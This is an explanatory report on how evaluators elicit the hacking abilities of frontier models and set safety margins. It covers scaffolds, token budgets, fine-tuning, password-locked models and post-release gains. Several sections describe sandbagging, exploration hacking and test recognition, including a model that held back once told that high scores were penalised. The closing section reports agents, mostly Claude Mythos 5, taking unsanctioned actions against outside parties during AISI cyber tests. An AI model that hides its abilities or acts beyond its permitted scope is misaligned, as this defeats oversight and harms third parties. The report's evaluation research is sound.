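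Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions once the faulty runs were excluded, but on the harder ones the strongest model had the largest gap between scaffolds. No scaffold suited every model. When models wrote a plan first, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the harder questions, the best result of any model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% on the easier ones. More tool calls didn't bring better results either. On the harder questions, models made about 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct and 6 to 9 with the other scaffolds, but they recovered from tool errors less often with ReAct.

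Building a good scaffold for a specialised task takes skilled work. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. Trying a second existing scaffold takes much less work and shows whether a score depends heavily on the first.

### Inference compute and repeated attempts

A larger token budget helps when a test stops the model before it has finished. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much it helps, using up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. When a model's context filled up, it wrote a summary to replace the earlier steps. Models could also submit another answer after a wrong one. For five of the benchmarks, the study compares the largest budget that other evaluators typically use with its own:

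| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
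| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence that extra tokens don't help, because the typical budgets were already large and the study less than doubled them. HealthBench is much better evidence that extra tokens can be useless, at least with this scaffold and scoring method. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

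McFadyen and colleagues also measured whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. They took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it into points per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The study treated a curve as nearly flat if g was below 1. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, g was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens per attempt. It was also above 1 for three of the five models tested at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges. The tests most relevant to a limit on hacking were therefore among those where the study did not reach a ceiling.

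Suppose a model solves 43 of 100 hacking tasks with 5 million tokens each and 46 with 10 million. Then g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that slope, the model would reach a threshold of 60 with about 250 million tokens per task, 25 times the larger budget. The slope might change, but the company should know whether the attackers it has in mind could pay for that many tokens.

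The expense is an obstacle for evaluators. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that soaring compute costs and the pace of development were putting pressure on the people who test frontier models. Readers often can't tell which settings an evaluator used. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

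Evaluators can also use tokens on separate attempts at a task. If a model solves the task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

That figure is right only for an attacker who can recognise a success and withstand the failures. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, though nineteen failed attempts may alert the victim. Someone who asks for expert advice may be unable to pick out the one good answer. Feedback on success had a large effect in McFadyen and colleagues' study, where repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it wasn't.

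Ten short attempts can beat one long attempt that uses the same total number of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues scored HealthBench answers as either good or bad, splitting the budget this way raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.78. An evaluator who had tried only longer attempts would have seen almost no improvement on that benchmark and might have stopped. On FrontierMath, the split added only 3 points on average, and three of the newest models did worse with it.

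### Fine-tuning on the task

Apart from helpful-only training, the methods so far don't change the model's weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that evaluators should also try changing the weights or the activations (the numbers a model computes internally), because varying only the input gives just a lower bound on what the model can do. Fine-tuning on the task is the most common way to change the weights, and it can remove a tendency to underperform that no prompt can overcome.

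In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators collect good solutions from experts or a better model and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success, which requires a reliable way to score the attempts. Both methods require permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack.

Imitation can fail because a human's way of working may not suit a model. Redwood Research notes that on one benchmark of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent that learned to work like an expert might do worse. A model might also recognise that it didn't write the solutions it is trained on, imitate them faithfully during training, and then underperform again when it writes its own.

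Reinforcement learning avoids both problems but can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries. A model might avoid good strategies deliberately, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Redwood Research thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try, but they can't do so if no human has thought of the strategy. Barnett and Thiergart say supervised training has the same difficulty, because nobody has examples of a type of security flaw that humans haven't discovered.

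Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, so that the score overstates what it could do before. This hardly matters for a limit that has to hold even if the model is stolen, because a thief could give it the same training. It matters more if the question is what the unmodified model might do by itself. Evaluators can reduce the risk of teaching the tested skill by training on tasks unlike those in the test, but then the model might do well on the training tasks and still underperform on the test.

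### Standing in for an attacker or bounding the model itself

Redwood Research uses the term *human-bounding elicitation* for tests that estimate how much a human adversary could get out of a model. The reasoning is that if a hundred full-time contractors with good tools can't get a model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist probably can't either. As long as nobody steals the model, the contractors can keep up with new techniques by reading the same published research as the terrorist and repeating the tests. But they can't represent everyone who would work on a model whose weights are public. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators may be less capable than a state's intelligence service, and may not know how capable it is because that information is secret.

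*Generalisation-bounding elicitation* bounds what the model might do by itself in real use, so the evaluators have no rival team to compare themselves with. Redwood Research says a developer would instead have to list the ways the model might underperform and show that helpful-only training removes most of them. For the rest, mainly sandbagging, the developer would have to argue either that the model is unlikely to underperform in that way or that task-specific fine-tuning stops it from doing so.

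The argument from fine-tuning depends on three further claims: a model that would sandbag on the test would also sandbag on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Redwood Research gives an example in which the first claim fails. A developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for testing. One test task is about colluding with other models. If the model sandbags only on collusion, the training never penalises its sandbagging. Random selection would help with thousands of tasks, but with ten it guarantees very little.

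A developer could argue that sandbagging is unlikely by showing that the model can't think of it as a strategy, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, or that it fails on hard tasks and not on easy ones. Redwood Research points out that holding back on a few tasks would make the pattern of scores look odd, and that if the model held back on many, the developer's ordinary efforts to improve it would probably train the habit away. This argument is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as fooling a detector that reads the model's activations.

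When Redwood Research wrote this, it thought models were barely on the edge of the reasoning that sandbagging requires. The 2026 results described below make that assumption much harder to rely on.

### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Researchers can check an elicitation method by hiding an ability that they know the model has and then trying to recover it. They can express the result as the share of the hidden ability recovered:

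R = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (full score − score while hidden)

R is 0 if the elicitation achieved nothing and 1 if it recovered everything.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password. On programming and mathematics problems, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

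The quality of the solutions mattered more than the number. When a weaker model wrote them, performance often stayed far below the full level, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the conclusions of a real evaluation in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on an earlier Claude model's output. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on programming tasks. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer for the training to reinforce.

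Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones. An evaluator who fine-tunes only on harmless tasks could therefore miss an ability that stays hidden on dangerous ones.

Greenblatt and colleagues hid the abilities with fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning may undo unusually easily. They tested this on small models locked from the start of training, and these took two to four times as many examples to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) later built stronger locks using *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that pushes a model's activations away from their original values whenever the password is absent. Methods that steer a model by adjusting its activations largely failed on these models.

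Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked at why such methods work on some locks and not on others. They used three small open models that answered science questions. For each layer of a model, they averaged the activations when it answered honestly and when it held back, and took the direction from one average to the other. They then edited the activations at a single layer while the model was holding back. If h is the list of activations, v is that direction (with length 1) and t is the usual honest value along it, the edit is:

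h → h + (t − h·v)v

This changes the activations only along that direction. The choice of layer matters because, according to the researchers, early layers record that the model should hold back and a later layer uses this record to determine the answer. The edit has to come late enough that the model can't write the record again, but before the answer is fixed.

The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs when applied at the right layer, and the median R was 0.96. It failed at every layer on the circuit-broken models, where the lock spreads across many layers. Tan and colleagues recovered the ability in those models by replaying the activations that the password had produced, and the exact password mattered surprisingly little. Both methods start from recordings of the model with its password or answering honestly, which an auditor may not have for an unfamiliar model.

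In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues made the exercise adversarial. A red team at AISI prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which were sandbagging. Three were not, but the red team made two of those behave oddly in other ways, such as switching languages, to confuse the blue team. One of the two sandbaggers, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on almost everything. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises with tools, and only when the tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation instead of two.

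The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using detectors that read the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and said that only Cedar should be deployed. It then had another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly.

The blue team was much better at eliciting the models' abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct solution to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the blue team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking exercises, and the researchers confirmed that it worked there only afterwards. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the blue team couldn't treat every improvement as proof of sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for setting an operating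 limit, because if one worked example makes a model much better at hacking, attackers may be able to achieve the same improvement, whatever the reason for the earlier score.

In that study, two easier kinds of training failed to remove the sandbagging: training the models not to refuse, and training them on tasks where they had performed honestly. The second failure agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found about unlocked subjects. Evaluators should therefore fine-tune on at least a few solved examples of the dangerous task. How well this would work on a model that sandbags for its own reasons is unknown. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit, and their project had only ten models and one blue team.

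### Sandbagging and recognising tests

In all these experiments, someone had made the model underperform, usually by training it to. *Propensities Please* (2026) tested whether a model would underperform when it merely had a reason to. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6 a set of data-analysis questions, and it never sandbagged. They then added a note explaining that the questions stood in for dangerous capabilities and that high scores would suggest the model could sabotage research. With the note, Kimi K2.6 sandbagged on 43% of the questions.

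Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents which taught it that the evaluation had real consequences and would penalise high scores. The rate rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it.

This shows that a model can underperform on a large scale because of what it believes about a test. It doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 sandbags on ordinary tests, since the note was unusually explicit and the model answered normally without it. Evaluators can check for this kind of underperformance by running the same questions with and without any mention of danger and comparing the scores. The check works less well for obviously dangerous tasks, because a model asked to break into a simulated hospital may guess the purpose without a note.

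A model can adapt its behaviour to a test only if it recognises the test. Taylor and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which frontier models showed awareness that they were being evaluated, behaved differently as a result, and could lower their performance to match a weaker model. These abilities make sandbagging possible, and the experiment with Kimi K2.6 shows what can happen when a model also has a reason to sandbag. In an informal comment in 2026, Taylor wrote that people can still usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, for example by reading the systems' written reasoning. Taylor expects this to become harder as models get better at recognising their circumstances and subverting oversight.

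### Signs of weak elicitation and when to stop

A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is the clearest sign that elicitation was incomplete. A flat curve is less informative because a limit on time or steps can flatten it artificially, so evaluators should check how the failed runs ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, about a third of the runs without feedback on TerminalBench stopped because they exhausted the budget, compared with none on HealthBench. This suggests that a larger budget might still help on TerminalBench but probably wouldn't on HealthBench.

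Transcripts reveal other problems. A refusal means that the helpful-only training was incomplete or that the wording triggered the refusal. Crashed tools and failed connections are weak evidence about the model's ability, and an evaluator who counts them as failures will underestimate it, as Starace's 14-point and 28-point figures illustrate. Near misses also matter, because a model that finds the flaw but formats its answer wrongly is closer to succeeding than its score suggests. If a second scaffold, one added sentence or a single solved example raises the score sharply, the earlier score was too low and the next change may raise it again.

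Evaluators have to stop somewhere, and they should decide where before they see the results. The company in the worked example might adopt this rule:

We stop trying to elicit more ability when two weeks of new ideas have raised the best score by fewer than 2 tasks and doubling the tokens adds less than 1 task. By then we must have tried at least two scaffolds, allowed as many tokens and attempts as the attackers we worry about could afford, and fine-tuned the model on solved examples of similar tasks. We must also have read a random sample of failed runs and fixed any refusals or broken tools. The same methods must recover at least 90% of a hacking ability that colleagues have hidden in a copy of the model.

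The numbers are illustrative, and a company should demand more if a mistake would do more harm. The final condition tests the evaluators, and ideally people outside their team choose how to hide the ability. Meeting the rule may take stronger tools and longer runs, which can make the tests more dangerous.

The rule's main weakness is that it detects when a team has run out of improvements, which can happen well before the model reaches its best performance. In the memory corruption tests with the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt after both 10 and 20 attempts. Anyone watching that curve would have stopped, but Naptime raised the score to 0.55. Requiring a second scaffold prevents this mistake only if the second one lacks the first one's limitation. If both of the company's scaffolds worked offline, its score of 46 could satisfy every condition even though the model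 could solve 63 tasks with internet access. A model that sandbags consistently would also produce a flat curve. Recovering an ability that colleagues hid with a password doesn't prove that the same methods would recover one that the model hides by itself.

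## Allowing for gains after release

The company in the worked example let its employees use version 4 of its model until 1 March because the model had solved only 46 tasks. The weights will not change during that period, but the model may be able to solve more tasks by the end of it because people will have found better ways to use it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls such improvements *post-training enhancements*. A limit that lasts for months has to allow for these enhancements as well as for anything the evaluators missed on the day of the test.

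### How a fixed model becomes more capable

Davidson and colleagues sort the enhancements into five kinds. People can teach a model to use tools such as a web browser, write better prompts, build scaffolds, have the model produce many answers and pick the best, or prepare better data for fine-tuning. All of these cost little compared with training a new model. The fine-tuning they studied typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Many organisations that cannot afford to train a frontier model can therefore still improve one.

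Falling prices have a similar effect. A criminal who can spend $100 on each target gets ten times as many tokens if the price drops to a tenth. In the earlier example about token budgets, the model solved about 10 more tasks for every tenfold increase in tokens. If that slope held and prices fell tenfold over a year, the model would solve 10 more tasks for the same money by the end of the year, a gain of about 0.8 a month, even if nobody improved the software.

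Other models can also make a model more capable after its release. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had several models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. A scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by 17 to 22 points, and scaffolds written by stronger models raised it further. Scaffolds from different models fixed partly different mistakes. A model can therefore become more dangerous when another company releases a better one.

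Developers can also improve a model by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's outputs. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model that roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks after its developers fine-tuned it on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This method doesn't work for the most capable model available, because there is no stronger model to supply the outputs.

### The compute-equivalent gain

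Ten extra points on a mathematics benchmark and ten extra points on a general knowledge quiz may be very different achievements, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit. They chose training compute, because models generally improve when developers train them with more of it. The *compute-equivalent gain*, or CEG, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Take a model trained with compute C, add the enhancement and record the score. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score:

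CEG = C′ / C

If an enhanced model does as well as an unenhanced one trained with five times the compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. Anthropic's "effective compute" measure applies the same idea to a whole model.

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, which give a lower bound on the CEG. For example, Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG on those benchmarks was above 20. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though its tools included a translator.

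For some enhancements, they had to assume that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, a better way to train a *verifier*, a model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems, raised scores by 8 percentage points. Training with 200 times the compute had raised them by 20 points, so the estimated CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Enhancement | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
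|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Verifier picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Learning from a stronger model (Orca) | About 10 | About 2.5% | 1 |
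| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. The very large figures are the least believable. Minerva, which was fine-tuned on scientific papers and answered by majority vote, had a CEG of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark under the straight-line method. Davidson and colleagues describe some of these estimates as implausibly high. A huge CEG may only mean that extra training compute does little for that task. Researchers who invent a technique also tend to publish the tests on which it does best, and some of the large models in the comparisons were undertrained, which made the small ones look better. Davidson and colleagues estimated a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning on more recent models.

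The measure often can't be applied to agents, which matter most for hacking, because no bare language model, however large, can do an agent's task. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that gains on the same task shrink as people add more enhancements, so two techniques with a CEG of 5 each would have a combined CEG below 25.

To use a CEG in setting a limit, the company has to convert it into a number of test tasks. Suppose its models gain 10 tasks for each tenfold increase in training compute. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 then adds 10 × log₁₀ 5, or about 7 tasks, and one with a CEG of 20 adds about 13. The model is 14 tasks short of the threshold, so a single good technique could close nearly all of that gap. A CEG doesn't show when such a technique will arrive, and Davidson and colleagues left the rate of improvement over time to future research.

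### What outsiders got out of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the model's hacking ability as comparable to that of an earlier model, o3. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 scored slightly below o3 on capture-the-flag tasks and solved none of the simulated networks unaided. Days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported very different results from the automated penetration testing system that XBOW sells. The system breaks into a customer's software, with permission, to find its flaws. When GPT-5 replaced the combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models that had powered the system, the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and the system broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

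These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they don't measure how much the platform added to GPT-5, because XBOW compared GPT-5 with other models inside the platform and gave no score for GPT-5 on the same tasks outside it. The figures suggest that OpenAI's comparison of models did not carry over to a different scaffold. GPT-5 looked no better than o3 in OpenAI's tests. XBOW had got little benefit from o3, but GPT-5 brought the largest improvement XBOW had seen. De Moor and Ziegler think this is partly because GPT-5 can write long, correct sequences of commands. OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds and that better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

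XBOW had built its platform before GPT-5 existed, so the gain arrived within days of the release. A developer that expected outsiders to improve on its score a little each month would not have allowed for that.

That autumn Palisade Research, an independent research organisation, entered GPT-5 in three capture-the-flag contests against human teams (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). Its researchers pasted the challenges into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few sentences, or used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the hardest contest GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. It solved one cryptography problem in 35 minutes, while the median human team solved it nearly six hours after the organisers published it.

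This isn't a matched test of OpenAI's figures either. The problems were different, and a person gave them to the model and sometimes showed it its errors. The published solving times are for GPT-5 Pro, which uses more computing than the version in OpenAI's capture-the-flag results. o3 wasn't entered in the same contests, so the result can't show that OpenAI was wrong to rate it and GPT-5 as comparable. It does show that a reader can learn little from the word "comparable" about what someone could do with GPT-5 and a short prompt. Reworr and colleagues still thought AI could not run a whole cyber operation by itself, which fits GPT-5's failure on OpenAI's simulated networks.

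The evidence from 2026 is less direct, because it compares scaffolds rather than comparing an outsider's result with a developer's report. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, tested two models, each with a neutral scaffold and with its developer's scaffold. Kimi K2.6 scored 3.7% with the neutral scaffold and 16.7% with its developer's, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 0% and 13.3%. An evaluator who used only the neutral scaffold would have recorded Qwen3.7-Max as completely unable to do the task, when any user of its developer's scaffold could have shown otherwise.

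The differences were much smaller in *RoadmapBench* (2026), which covers long software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% with one scaffold and 32.2% with another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, warns that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". That seems right for some combinations of model and scaffold, but the error varies too much for a single correction to suit every model.

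### Setting the margin

A company can put these gains into a simple rule. Let m be the best score that its evaluators reached with the tests the limit permits. Let r be the expected gain in tasks per month, T the number of months until the next test, and u an allowance for conditions that nobody has tested. The model stays within the limit if

m + rT + u < threshold

In the worked example, m is 46 and the threshold is 60. Suppose the company has kept its previous model, which solved 22 tasks when it was new and solves 34 six months later with the latest scaffolds and prompts. That is a gain of 2 tasks a month. If the next test is six months away, the sum is 46 + 2 × 6 = 58, and the new model passes. But the company has not tested the new model with internet access. If it adds 5 tasks to allow for that, the sum is 63 and the model fails.

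The evaluators have the same results in both cases, so the verdict depends on the test they were not permitted to run. Any allowance of 2 or more would have reversed the verdict. In the example, internet access adds 17 tasks, so an allowance of 5 is far too small, but it still leads to the right decision.

| Gain per month (r) | Allowance (u) | Sum after six months | Time before the sum reaches 60 |
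|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 58 (passes) | 7 months |
| 2 | 5 | 63 (fails) | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 5 | 57 (passes) | 9 months |
| 4 | 0 | 70 (fails) | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 17 | 75 (fails) | None, because it starts at 63 |

If the company is unsure about r, it can test more often. Testing more often doesn't help with u, because an attacker with an internet connection has the extra ability from the first day. Scaffolds that outsiders have already built, such as XBOW's, also belong in u. The monthly gain r covers techniques that people have yet to invent or adopt.

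T should run until the company can act on the next result, which is later than the day the test begins. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish its testing and reach a decision within about a month. If the company in the example also needs a month, T is 7, and the sum is 60 even with no allowance for internet access. If the company publishes the weights, it can't recall them, so T has no end and any steady gain will eventually take the model past the threshold.

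A company can also build some of the margin into the scoring. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met once the model had passed half the tasks. A lenient pass mark allows for tasks the model solves unreliably, which a better scaffold might help it solve reliably, but not for tasks it never solves without a connection.

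### How far to trust the estimates

The figure of 2 tasks a month came from one earlier model over one six-month period. Some techniques produce a gain only once, such as having a model answer many times and taking the most common answer, which Davidson and colleagues suggest may leave little room for improvement. They expect agent scaffolds and tool use to keep getting better, and they note that larger models often benefit more than smaller ones from the same technique. A new model might therefore gain faster than the old one did.

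*RoadmapBench* is evidence for the opposite pattern, since the choice of scaffold mattered least for one of the strongest models. Gains may not transfer between developers either. Starace found that dividing the work among several roles helped both the weakest and the strongest of Anthropic's models but not two frontier models from other companies. The best basis for r is probably a recent model from the same family. A company should set r at a value it would be surprised to see exceeded, because a value based on the average rate of gain would be too low for a model that gains faster.

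The formula also assumes that scores rise smoothly, but an attack usually requires many steps to go right. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the attack in 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of attempts. If a better scaffold raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the success rate jumps to about 36%. An evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have had almost no warning. Partly for this reason, *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to justify the safety of advanced AI systems, recommends measuring abilities on a continuous scale by testing component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous one. An evaluator who tested each step of the 20-step attack would start from a score of 80% per step and could watch it rise.

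Both r and u depend on tests that the limit restricts. The company retested its previous model offline, so its figure for r leaves out every technique that needs a connection. To estimate u, it needs at least one model that someone has tested both online and offline. If it has always forbidden online tests, its value of 5 for u is a guess. The formula can't improve the guess, but using it requires the company to write down a number that a reviewer can dispute.

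Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its first policy, which called for a sixfold scaling buffer. In October 2024, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic asked for informal forecasts and still described the effects of later modification or theft as very difficult to estimate.

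Outsiders could supply some of the missing evidence. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two hacking contests in which anyone could enter an AI system. The AI teams placed in the top 5% of one contest and the top 10% of the other, and the prizes totaled $7,500. Petrov and Volkov propose *elicitation bounties*, prizes for getting the most out of a model. The company could offer one for its previous model and compare the winning score with its own evaluators' best. The difference would show roughly how much the evaluators tend to miss, although a criminal with a better method would have little reason to enter.

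When a model is far below the threshold, errors in r and u matter much less. In a comment on *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company's earlier tests had involved "significant under-elicitation". The employee still considered the risk low, because the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. Developers can rely less on this distance as their models improve.

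### Tests that give no distance

The formula needs a score that can still rise. AISI built its Zero Energy range in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave it stronger security controls than an earlier range, The Last Ones, and did not deliberately plant a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" than it did.

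GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to break into a network that a security team is defending. A perfect score on an undefended network doesn't show whether the model is just short of that threshold, far short of it or already past it, so using 100% as m in the formula would give a meaningless result.

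A score of zero has the same defect. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the next model tested solved it every time, so complete solutions give no trend from which to estimate r. Evaluators can learn more from a saturated range by recording the time and cost of each run, which can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%.

OpenAI rebuilt one of its saturated tests, ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on a version that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, so evaluators have a usable scale again. But the model's training data may have included some of the older vulnerabilities, in which case the original 100% overstated its ability.

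Another way to keep some distance is to include tasks that no model can yet do. The security evaluator Irregular sets models to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, these are the success rates for two successive OpenAI models:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
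| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite tasks leave room for later models to improve, but they are not a reliable safety margin. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the difficulty levels evidently don't match the order in which models acquire these skills. A model that fails every Elite task could solve some of them after a single improvement.

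### The cost of wide margins

Every allowance restricts some models that would have done no harm. The worked example includes a second model, which matches the first on every offline test but solves only 52 tasks with internet access. If it gains 2 tasks a month and the company tests it every three months, it would reach 58 by its next test, so basic containment would be enough. But if the company gives it the allowance of 17 that the first model requires, the sum is 46 + 6 + 17 = 69, and the company pays for strong containment that it doesn't need.

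If such a margin delays a release, it also delays defensive uses of the model, such as looking for flaws before criminals find them, as XBOW's customers do. Buhl and colleagues note that inability arguments don't yet account for the defensive use of capabilities. If enough allowances were added together, every useful model would fail the test, and the result would no longer influence the decision. Anthropic accepted some of these drawbacks in version 2.2 of its policy, which anticipated a substantial period in which the company would apply stronger safeguards to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold, because it could not confidently rule out the risk.

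A developer that keeps control of the weights can use a smaller margin if it watches for gains instead of allowing for all of them in advance. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the inputs and outputs of their online services and stop risky enhancements. *Safety Cases* also treats monitoring progress in scaffolding as an alternative to a margin, provided that the developer can withdraw the model. Monitoring can replace some of rT, because the developer can respond as new techniques appear. It is a poor substitute for u, because an ability that outsiders can use on the first day may cause harm before anyone notices it.

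For u, the better answer is to run the missing test. If the sum fails because of an untested condition, the company can temporarily adopt strong containment and test both models with internet access. The first model then stays under strong containment. For the second, the allowance for internet access falls to zero, and the company can return it to basic containment for three months at a time. The wide margin will have required one period of extra containment and one test. If nobody can run the test safely even under strong containment, the second model stays restricted for as long as the doubt lasts, and the objection to wide margins still applies in full.

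## Deciding which tests are safe to run

The company in the worked example still lacks one test, of the model working without safeguards and with an internet connection. It would never offer that version to customers, but testing it doesn't require releasing it. Evaluators ordinarily run the unrestricted model in a contained environment and use the result to decide what other people may do with the restricted one, so the limits on release don't restrict the test.

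In the notation used earlier, the company got stuck because one limit, L, covered both its everyday work and its tests. If it chooses containment for the test separately, and calls that C, the equation becomes

L = f(m(e(C)))

L now appears only on the left, so each choice of C gives exactly one limit. A short period of strong containment can therefore determine the limit.

The weak point is C, because how strong containment must be depends on what the model can do, and nobody knows that before the test. Almost any containment was enough while models were poor hackers, but in 2026 several organisations learned that theirs was no longer strong enough.

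### The open connection at AISI

AISI's cyber ranges followed the standard approach. Agents had open internet access and no classifiers to block them, but they worked on virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems.

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff soon found that an agent had been acting against people who had nothing to do with the test, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run. The transcripts showed 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, going back to 25 July. Most came from one model, according to AISI's counts and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026):

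| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

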